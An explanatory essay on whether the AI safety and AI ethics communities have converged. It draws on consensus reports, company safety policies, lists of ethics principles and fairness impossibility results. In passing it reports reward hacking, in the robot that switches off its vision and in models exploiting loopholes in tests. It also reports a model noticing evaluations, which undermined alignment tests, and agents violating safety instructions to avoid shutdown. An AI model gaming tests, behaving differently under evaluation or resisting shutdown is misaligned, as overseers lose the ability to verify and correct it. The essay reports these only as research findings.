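# Have AI safety and AI ethics groups converged on shared problems and solutions?

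## Who works on AI risk and what counts as convergence

Several kinds of organisation study or try to prevent the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, supply much of the thinking. Companies build the systems, standards bodies and governments write rules and run tests, and campaign groups put pressure on all of them. Some people in these groups think the groups now agree on the problems and how to address them. Others think the agreement is thin or nonexistent. Judging between these views requires knowing who the groups are and what would count as convergence.

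### The two research communities

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety and AI ethics communities both took shape in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. AI safety concerns systems that fail, are misused or escape human control. It first focused on alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. Concern about alignment goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI more intelligent than people could end human life.

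Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into a list of experiments researchers could run on ordinary machine learning systems. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
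- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

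Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary for this work and often too speculative to help it. They also wrote that they strongly supported research on fairness, privacy and security, but left those subjects to others. Safety researchers have since added interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. Much of this work now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

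AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of systems already in use. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in February 2018. FAccT, which then had a different name, first met in New York. It expected more than 450 people, including computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and policymakers, and gave one of its two prizes to a study of software that screens calls to a child-protection hotline.

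Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat these two conferences as the venues for AI ethics and note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead. This makes the two communities hard to compare, because anyone doing so can collect the ethics papers from two sets of proceedings but has to decide lab by lab what counts as safety.

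Safety and ethics researchers were also less separate in the early years than their labels suggest. The programme for the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in 2018 had an hour on value alignment, including a paper on machines that resist correction, followed by an hour on bias and fairness with the same chairman. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with threats to human survival. In 2026 safety and ethics researchers again met at the same conference, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Since they had already shared a conference in 2018, this is weak evidence that they have moved closer.

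### Companies, standards bodies, governments and campaigners

AI companies build the frontier models, do a good deal of the safety research, and publish policies on how they will test for dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Companies and researchers are overlapping groups. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post on Google's research blog that announced *Concrete Problems*, described the paper as joint work by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei, the paper's lead author, now runs Anthropic.

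Standards bodies write documents for organisations to follow, and auditors can check compliance with some of them. ISO and IEC jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC draft technical standards meant to show companies how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Ethics is a fairly new subject for standards bodies. A panel at the first AIES discussed how product standards had traditionally covered safety and whether devices work together, and how the engineering association IEEE had started thirteen projects on matters such as transparency and accountability.

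Government AI institutes test frontier models, often before release, and publish methods and findings. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST.

Campaign groups write open letters, reports and proposals for laws. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, gathers signatures for a statement against unsafe superintelligence. Civil-rights organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union also argue about AI, usually from an AI ethics perspective.

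### Agreement at one moment and convergence over time

Groups converge when they come to differ less than they once did, so groups that agreed from the start have not converged. In political science, *Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of a policy's features across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure convergence by comparing the standard deviation of policies, or how widely they spread around their average, at two dates. Convergence has occurred if σ(t₂) < σ(t₁). Suppose three companies promise to re-test their models every 2, 6 and 10 months respectively, and a year later every 5, 6 and 7 months. The average is six months on both dates, but the standard deviation has dropped from about 3.3 to 0.8 months.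 If all three had instead moved to ten months, they would have converged completely, but on a laxer rule. Holzinger and Knill therefore treat the direction of a change separately from its degree.

Most of what AI groups agree about is not numerical, but showing convergence still requires two dates and a clear statement of which groups one is comparing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which covered biological weapons. This establishes that the three companies agreed on this at one date. Showing that they converged would also require evidence that their positions had earlier differed. By December 2025, twelve companies had policies, an increase that Holzinger and Knill would count under the scope of convergence. They warn that a subgroup can converge on a position far from everyone else's,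 leaving the whole population more varied than before.

Knill's definition also does not specify what causes convergence. Two countries with ageing populations may adopt similar policies without consulting each other, one may copy the other, or a lender may force the same policy on both. People can therefore agree that AI groups have grown more alike but disagree about whether evidence persuaded those groups.

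### Five levels of agreement

*Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt, 2001) addresses a similar dispute about government reform. Ministers and consultants said that every developed country was adopting the same businesslike methods, but some scholars did not see this happening. Pollitt separated convergence in talk, official decisions, working practice and results. Britain, France, Belgium and Italy all adopted a citizen's charter, a set of promises about public services, between 1991 and 1993. Those decisions suggest rapid convergence, but Italy had to relaunch its charter in 1995, and in 1998 most Italians could not remember hearing of it.

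Agreement on AI risk can be divided into five levels: words, problems, methods, thresholds and conduct. Agreement at the later levels generally commits a group to more.

Groups can use the same term and mean different things by it. The University of York's blog post *A tale of two research communities* (2020) explains that two communities use the phrase "AI safety". One consists of safety engineers who set requirements for systems such as assistive flight systems and gather evidence that the systems meet them. The other studies AI more intelligent than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025) find a similar split over "alignment" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety researchers treat it as a question of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a question of justice and ask whose values the system serves.

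Groups agree on a problem when they have the same harm in mind and expect it to happen in the same way, even if they want to study it by different methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety, ethics and neighbouring fields and found wide agreement that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people. But technical researchers tended to put less value on studies with human participants, which are the obvious way to get that evidence.

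Two laboratories that agree on a method can run the same test and still set different thresholds, meaning the results at which something has to change. A laboratory may also fail to act on the threshold it has set, because doing so may mean delaying a product while competitors sell theirs. Holzinger and Knill argue more generally that a government's adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of whether it will carry it out.

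We also can't safely infer shared beliefs from similar actions. Houlihan's *Sport policy convergence* describes countries that spent heavily on elite athletes in much the same way but for unrelated reasons. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition, Canada a stronger national identity, and Australia parity with its former imperial ruler. Similarly, two AI companies might restrict the same feature because one fears terrorism and the other fears lawsuits.

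### One risk at all five levels: help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are a good test case for convergence because so many groups name them. The groups agree, at least in wording. The three policies METR compared in 2024 all covered the possibility that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and companies that wrote policies later, such as the Emirati firm G42, covered it too.

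The phrase can refer to different threats. A policy template from METR distinguishes a model that could let a person without the relevant expertise make a weapon from one that could help experts make an exceptionally severe one. G42's threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, has a version of each, covering both someone with only introductory biology and the design of novel weapons. These are different problems. The amateur needs instruction in things that experts already know, so a company might mainly try to make its model refuse. An expert team could be looking for a new idea, and a request for one may look like ordinary research. Houlihan would call this a matter of altitude, since policies that look identical in general terms can differ in their details.

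Methods differ as well. G42's policy names its preliminary tests, which include the public biology question sets LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio. It then lists closer tests that compare a model's answers about weapons development with the ability of experts. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer fixes in advance which test results would mean that a model has crossed a threshold. That leaves room for better tests but makes it harder for an outsider to say whether Anthropic and G42 are measuring the same thing.

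Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds partly overlap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's "High" level both describe significant help to people with some technical training. Anthropic's upper threshold covers models that would "significantly help" efforts involving novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Whether a model crosses it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. Anthropic judged that one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed it, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also cites a reading of the same words, taken "at face value", on which that model and many others already give significant help. Two companies could therefore adopt the same wording and still apply different thresholds.

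One way round this is to compare expected harm instead of wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes how to calculate it from an attack tree, a branching diagram of the ways an attack could happen. The calculation multiplies the probability of each leaf of the tree by its harm, then adds the products. In an invented example, a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 10 million each come to 1,000 expected deaths. Two companies with very differently worded policies might therefore tolerate the same risk. The difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities well.

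Conduct is what a company does once a model reaches its threshold. The policies METR compared in 2024 call for stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. METR's template also has a section on halting development and deployment. These are promises, but agreement in conduct would mean that several companies, each with a finished and valuable model over its threshold, actually held the model back or restricted it in comparable ways.

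### Four views of the agreement

People who think safety and ethics researchers now share an agenda point to reports the two groups write together and topics on which both publish. The best support for this view would be evidence that their overlap in problems and methods has grown since the 2010s.

Another view is that the agreement is mostly in words, just as many organisations can endorse "fairness" as an ethical principle but mean different things by it. The useful evidence on this view comes from comparing definitions, tests and thresholds, for example those for biological weapons.

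Others hold that safety and ethics remain separate projects with different aims, regardless of what statements their members sign. Co-authorship records and paper topics are the most direct evidence on this question.

The remaining view is that the groups have become more alike because of shared funding and imitation. Researchers could test this by tracing funding and careers, looking for copied wording, and checking whether groups with different funders reached the same conclusions independently.

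## The view that researchers now share an agenda

The case for a shared agenda rests on consensus documents, in which many experts state what they jointly accept. Since 2023, experts from competing companies and rival countries have written several about AI risk. The Singapore Consensus is the most relevant because it covers what researchers should work on next. The *International AI Safety Report* and a new United Nations panel summarise the evidence, and a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists has produced short joint statements.

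### Singapore in 2025: three areas of research

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which technical research would help make AI safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agreed on. A committee of eight, including the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, prepared the first draft. It drew on earlier lists of priorities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and academic groups. Everyone at the conference could comment, and the text was revised several times.

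The participants sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of social effects, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without exposing the company's trade secrets. Development follows steps from safety engineering, in which engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to validate the specification, since a system can meet it and still not be what users or society needed. Control begins once a system is in use and covers monitoring it, stepping in when it misbehaves, and tracking AI across the wider economy.

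Song and colleagues also argue that competitors might agree on this. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information, and AI companies could do the same with risk thresholds, tests and ways of verifying promises. No company or country benefits from an AI accident, so sharing this kind of research does them little harm.

### Singapore in 2026: a fourth area and new priorities

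Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes.

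This edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards don't prevent. Examples include screening commercial DNA orders, patching software faster and sharing incident reports. The 2025 text covered resilience briefly, as part of control. The contributors made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough.

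The contributors also set new priorities, starting with misuse. They cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, and say several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping with biological weapons. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make misuse harder to prevent. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

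The remaining new priority is AI that resists oversight. Reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues named as a problem in 2016, is now a leading concern for test writers because models find loopholes in their tests. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Companies also use AI to supervise other AI, so their staff may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

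This suggests that views could have converged simply because the evidence arrived. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Someone who dismissed reward hacking as speculation in 2016 could reasonably have changed their mind by 2026. But safety researchers had reward hacking and scalable oversight on their agenda from the start, so any convergence on these problems has been by the companies, officials and other researchers who have since taken them up.

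The 2026 agenda also covers current harms to people who use AI and to people affected by others' use of it. A note for policymakers gives sexual deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health their own headings, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This is some evidence that the safety agenda has moved towards the concerns of AI ethics, although discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics, has no heading of its own.

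In their conclusion the contributors report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities".

### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report deals with AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision. It sets out ten principles for managing their risks:

| Stage | Principle | What it asks of developers and users |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give an agent only the tools and permissions its task needs |
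| | Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Keep records of its actions that nobody can secretly alter |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Find out how it fails before release, then release it in phases |
| | Adversarial resilience | Test it against attacks, including attacks through its tools |
| | Multi-agent stability | Check whether errors spread and grow between agents |
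| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Watch for departures from authorised behaviour and contain them |
| | Interruptibility | Build in ways to stop it that it can't disable |
| | Legibility | Present its plans and choices in terms people can understand |
| | Human oversight | Require human decisions at set points, depending on the risk |

Some of the agreement extends to solutions. Companies have built similar controls that make an AI agent stop before a consequential step and wait for a person. OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let the user either approve an action or take over and change its details. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject each action. Governments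 also overlap, since the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and a Chinese framework all call for AI decisions that people can understand.

However, the companion report's method favours finding agreement. The report looked for principles that several sources had adopted independently, and counted these as signs of convergence. A search for differences might have made the same companies look less alike. The report concedes that convergence on agents is thinner than in more established areas, and calls its findings exploratory. It also says that a shared method may be weak. For example, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both warn that people who see too many requests for approval begin to grant them without looking.

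The ten principles also leave out the hardest subjects. They cover agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, but not agents that work exactly as built and pursue the wrong goals effectively, the classic fear in AI safety. The writers also accept that an agent could satisfy every principle and still contribute to harm among people who have nothing to do with its operation, a typical concern of AI ethics. Safety and ethics researchers could therefore both endorse the list without resolving their disagreements.

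### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a regular assessment of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The British government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

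Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of that panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China but not the United States.

Nominees advise the writers, who incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text. Where researchers disagree, the writers describe the dispute. They also warn that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. Because of the panel, serious objections from many countries probably reached the writers, but the 29 governments do not necessarily accept the conclusions.

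The 2026 edition presents many points as settled. AI is improving quickly but unevenly, and models can fail at simple tasks while doing well at difficult ones. Criminals use it for fraud, blackmail and making intimate images of people without their consent. Testing before release has become less reliable, and since every safeguard has weaknesses, developers should use several together. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas.

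Economists also disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those AI eliminates. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. It is unclear how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold back someone who has an AI's instructions for a biological weapon. AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Many of these disputes are about the size and timing of risks the writers assume exist, so people can agree on the list of risks and still disagree about how much to spend on each.

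The field moves too fast for a yearly report, so the *International AI Safety Report* team also publishes updates between editions (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were combining safeguards in layers, an approach known as defence in depth, but that skilled attackers who had ten tries still got past them about half the time. The Singapore Consensus uses the same layered approach, but its drafters built on the *International AI Safety Report*, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

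The 2026 International AI Safety Report weakens the case that safety and ethics share an agenda, because it leaves out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It concentrates instead on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and his co-writers say that uncertainty is greatest about these risks, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel, which covers the broader concerns. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't show that the two groups have converged on the same problems.

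### Chinese and Western scientists, and the UN panel

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. Bengio and Russell convened them with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both based in China. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers about its ability to do these things.

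These red lines are more demanding than a list of research topics, and agreement on them across a political rivalry is impressive. But developers can obey a red line only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. More than two years later, the 2026 Singapore Consensus still listed defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control as a task for researchers.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreement. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

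The UN report comes closest of these documents to an agenda that safety and ethics researchers could share. It covers agents that violate safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and novices who might use AI to cause biological or financial harm. It also covers surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies, and deepfake videos, 99% of which target women and girls. In one case study, machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel could not consider military uses of AI because the General Assembly had excluded them.

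The panel's members broadly agree, but not completely. They affirm the findings in general and don't have to endorse every point. They also list areas where they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity, and whether existing forms of governance work.

Groups can share a research agenda and still describe a risk differently. On biological weapons, the UN panel considers the extent of the risk from non-state actors poorly understood. In the same month, the Singapore contributors wrote that a major biological attack using AI might be possible "within months or years". The two statements are compatible, and both groups want more research, but a government deciding how urgently to act would get a different impression from each.

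These documents also share contributors. Bengio helped lead all four efforts. Russell, Yao and Zhang sit on the 2026 Singapore steering committee and are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. This overlap makes the documents' agreement less surprising and therefore weaker evidence that the wider field agrees.

### Who took part in Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists 94 contributors, excluding the steering committee, writing coordinators and secretariat. Of these, 35 work for non-profits, 22 for companies, 17 for universities, 14 for governments or the UN, and 6 for public laboratories. Sorting them required some judgement. This count treats Mila, a Montreal research institute, as a university, and an international AI association as part of the academic centre listed beside it.

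Most of the non-profits work on AI safety or AI governance, and four contributors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. Humane Intelligence and Digital Futures Lab are among the few that focus mainly on the social effects of AI already in use. No trade union, consumer group or civil-rights organisation is represented. There are also fairly few university researchers, and ten of the 17 work in Singapore. Academics have more influence on the 14-member steering committee, where they hold eight seats.

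So the list is good evidence that companies, government institutes and safety organisations can agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that AI ethics researchers agree with them. The contributors acknowledge part of this problem, noting that they drafted the text in English, that they come from only some parts of the world, and that billions of people who don't use AI have no part in the conversation. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials call the Consensus a living document and invite comments from governments, industry and civil society, though outsiders can comment only after others have drafted the agenda.

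Contributors were invited, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. A signature from someone at OpenAI or Huawei shows that a knowledgeable employee finds the agenda reasonable, but it does not commit either company to anything. Contributing in a personal capacity also means people can speak more freely, since they aren't negotiating for an employer.

Comparing the two editions provides limited evidence about convergence. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee returned to the steering committee in 2026, but only 19 of the 94 contributors in 2026 had also contributed in 2025. If the second group agreed more than the first, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have taken part. The organisers describe rounds of comments, not a vote or survey, so outsiders cannot tell how many contributors objected to a given priority or whether that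 number fell between editions.

The Singapore Conference on AI said in presenting the 2025 edition that it aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus". Drafters with that aim will naturally keep what most people accept and soften or drop the rest. They did leave some doubts in the 2026 text, questioning whether interpretability research has practical advantages over simpler methods and warning that companies might use research on overseeing powerful AI to justify building systems that people can't monitor.

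### What the contributors agreed to

The 2026 edition calls itself a "shared, prioritised research agenda", but its conclusion says that contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the items. They agree more about what belongs on the list than about its order. The list can still show a funder that testing dangerous abilities and monitoring agents are widely respected subjects, but it helps less if the funder can afford only one of them.

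The text is also expressly "not a policy document", so it doesn't commit its contributors to a position on the questions that divide them most sharply in public, such as whether governments should license frontier models or halt their development. The contributors argue that agreement on research can come first because it benefits everyone and puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. That makes research a realistic place for rivals to start, but it also makes their agreement a poor guide to what they would accept if safety meant delaying a product.

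The Singapore meeting is good evidence that the people present agreed on problems, and some evidence that they agreed on methods, especially for agents. The contributors list agreed risk thresholds among the subjects that still need work in every policy area, and company frameworks already set different thresholds. On conduct, the contributors write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

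## The view that the agreement is mostly in words

Other experts had reported broad agreement about AI before the Singapore contributors did. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and non-profits published well over a hundred lists of ethical principles for AI, and researchers who compared the lists found the same few words in most of them. Critics thought the lists shared little beyond those words.

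### The boom in AI principles

*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) says that a British research council published principles for robotics in 2010, but that many scholars trace the trend of publishing such principles to a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 documents, 129 of them from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Jessica Fjeld told Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that she had seemed to hear of a new set of principles "every other day". She recognised some of the vocabulary each time but couldn't tell how similar the documents were.

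Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the ethical vocabulary of 84 documents into 11 values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The other six values each appeared in fewer than half, from beneficence (doing good) in 41 down to solidarity in 6. No value appeared in all 84, but Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around the first five.

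Other reviewers found much the same. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) grouped all 47 principles from six prominent documents under five headings. Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice came from medical ethics. They added "explicability", meaning that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. They called the overlap "impressive and reassuring". Fjeld and her colleagues compared 36 documents and found fairness in all of them, and privacy and accountability in 97%. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the principles in 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 groups. The most common were close to those Jobin and colleagues had found, plus reliability and safety.

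These high percentages partly reflect how the reviewers counted. Jobin and colleagues' heading for justice and fairness also covers diversity, accessibility, and the right to challenge a decision, so a document counts if it mentions any of these. Broader headings produce more agreement, and the reviewers used between 5 and 17 headings. They also gave each document equal weight, although Gornet, Delarue and colleagues point out in *Mapping AI Ethics* that such texts range from short, vague statements to records of democratic debates.

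The reviews also provide little evidence of convergence over time, since most of them treat all their documents as a single group. Corrêa and colleagues do give some figures by year, in which the most cited principles changed from fairness, reliability and dignity in 2014 to accountability in 2017 and transparency in 2018.

The boom seems to have ended. Corrêa and colleagues found 167 documents in an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, and Yilma found 173 there in January 2024, though an inventory can also stop growing because nobody is updating it. By 2025 there were enough surveys of principles that *Toward Effective AI Governance* reviewed the surveys themselves.

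### The OECD and UNESCO principles

Governments also adopted principles jointly. In May 2019, 42 countries signed up to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. According to *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students*, the Recommendation has ten principles, including fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, and "proportionality and do no harm".

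Most of this vocabulary was already familiar. The OECD and UNESCO texts mainly added the endorsement of states, which can pass laws, unlike companies or charities. UNESCO also involved more countries. Jobin and colleagues had found no documents issued by African or South American countries on their own, but nearly all of those countries belong to UNESCO. Proportionality was a more substantial addition, because it concerns whether a purpose justifies using AI at all, while most of the common principles concern how to use it well. Neither text is legally binding.

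### Shared words, different meanings

Jobin and colleagues qualified their own finding, reporting that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out.

Transparency, the most popular value, shows all of these differences. Some organisations wanted developers to publish source code, others wanted them to explain how they use data, and others only wanted people to know when they were dealing with AI. Some valued transparency as a way to reduce harm and others as a way to win customers' trust. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company that favours software for explaining decisions and a regulator that wants to inspect the company's records can both sincerely endorse transparency.

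Definitions of other principles also conflict. The Internet Society, a non-profit, linked fairness to AI providing social and economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as AI systems not unjustly harming people. A company might have to share the benefits of its products to meet the first definition, but would only have to avoid harming people unjustly to meet the second. Corrêa and colleagues also repeat an example about privacy from Fjeld's study. A Chinese white paper from 2018 accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to, whereas an Indian strategy paper proposed educating the public so that they could give meaningful consent.

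Organisations had different priorities too. In Corrêa and colleagues' collection, governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability, and civil-society groups for fairness. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of another comparison, companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other institutions did. National lists add their own concerns. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, Japan's principles include fair competition and innovation, and South Korea's include solidarity.

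The broadest headings combine the concerns of safety and ethics researchers, so both groups can endorse the same heading without having converged. Floridi and Cowls placed both the protection of personal privacy and the Asilomar warnings about an AI arms race and AI that repeatedly improves itself under non-maleficence. Someone worried about superintelligence and someone worried about data brokers would therefore count as agreeing. Corrêa and colleagues combined "human-centeredness" and "alignment" in one group, which they describe as a catch-all.

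They also sorted documents by the dangers that motivated them. About 47% dealt only with present problems, such as discrimination, and about 2% only with hypothetical future ones, such as superintelligent AI. The remaining 52% covered both. That figure may overstate the overlap between ethics and safety, because the mixed category included documents about job losses and environmental damage, and a document could qualify without mentioning loss of control.

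### Two meanings of fairness that cannot both hold

Defining the words more carefully might not settle these differences. Careful definitions of fairness showed that the disagreement about it was deeper than it had seemed.

Suppose a court uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. The base rate, the proportion who will reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the classifier flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't.

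| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The classifier is fair in the sense that it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. But a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B. A judge who treats all flagged defendants alike will be much too harsh on those from group B.

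The general formula is

PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

where p is the base rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the chance that a flag is right. With TPR and FPR fixed, PPV falls as the base rate falls, because more of the flags come from people who were never going to reoffend.

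Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges this relationship to give the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the designers now require flags to be right 80% of the time in both groups and the classifier to catch 80% of reoffenders in each. The formula gives a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, so people in group A who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The designers could lower group A's rate to 5% as well, but keeping its flags 80% reliable would then mean catching only 20% of its reoffenders. They cannot equalize all three rates at once.

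A real dispute had already followed this pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by American courts, was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. Of these defendants, 51% of those who were black reoffended, compared with 39% of those who were white. With those rates, her formula implies that a tool whose high-risk scores were equally reliable for both races, and which caught the same share of reoffenders in each, would still wrongly flag black defendants who did not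 reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be true cases.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases get the same average score in each group.
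- Balance for the negative class: everyone else also gets the same average score in each group.

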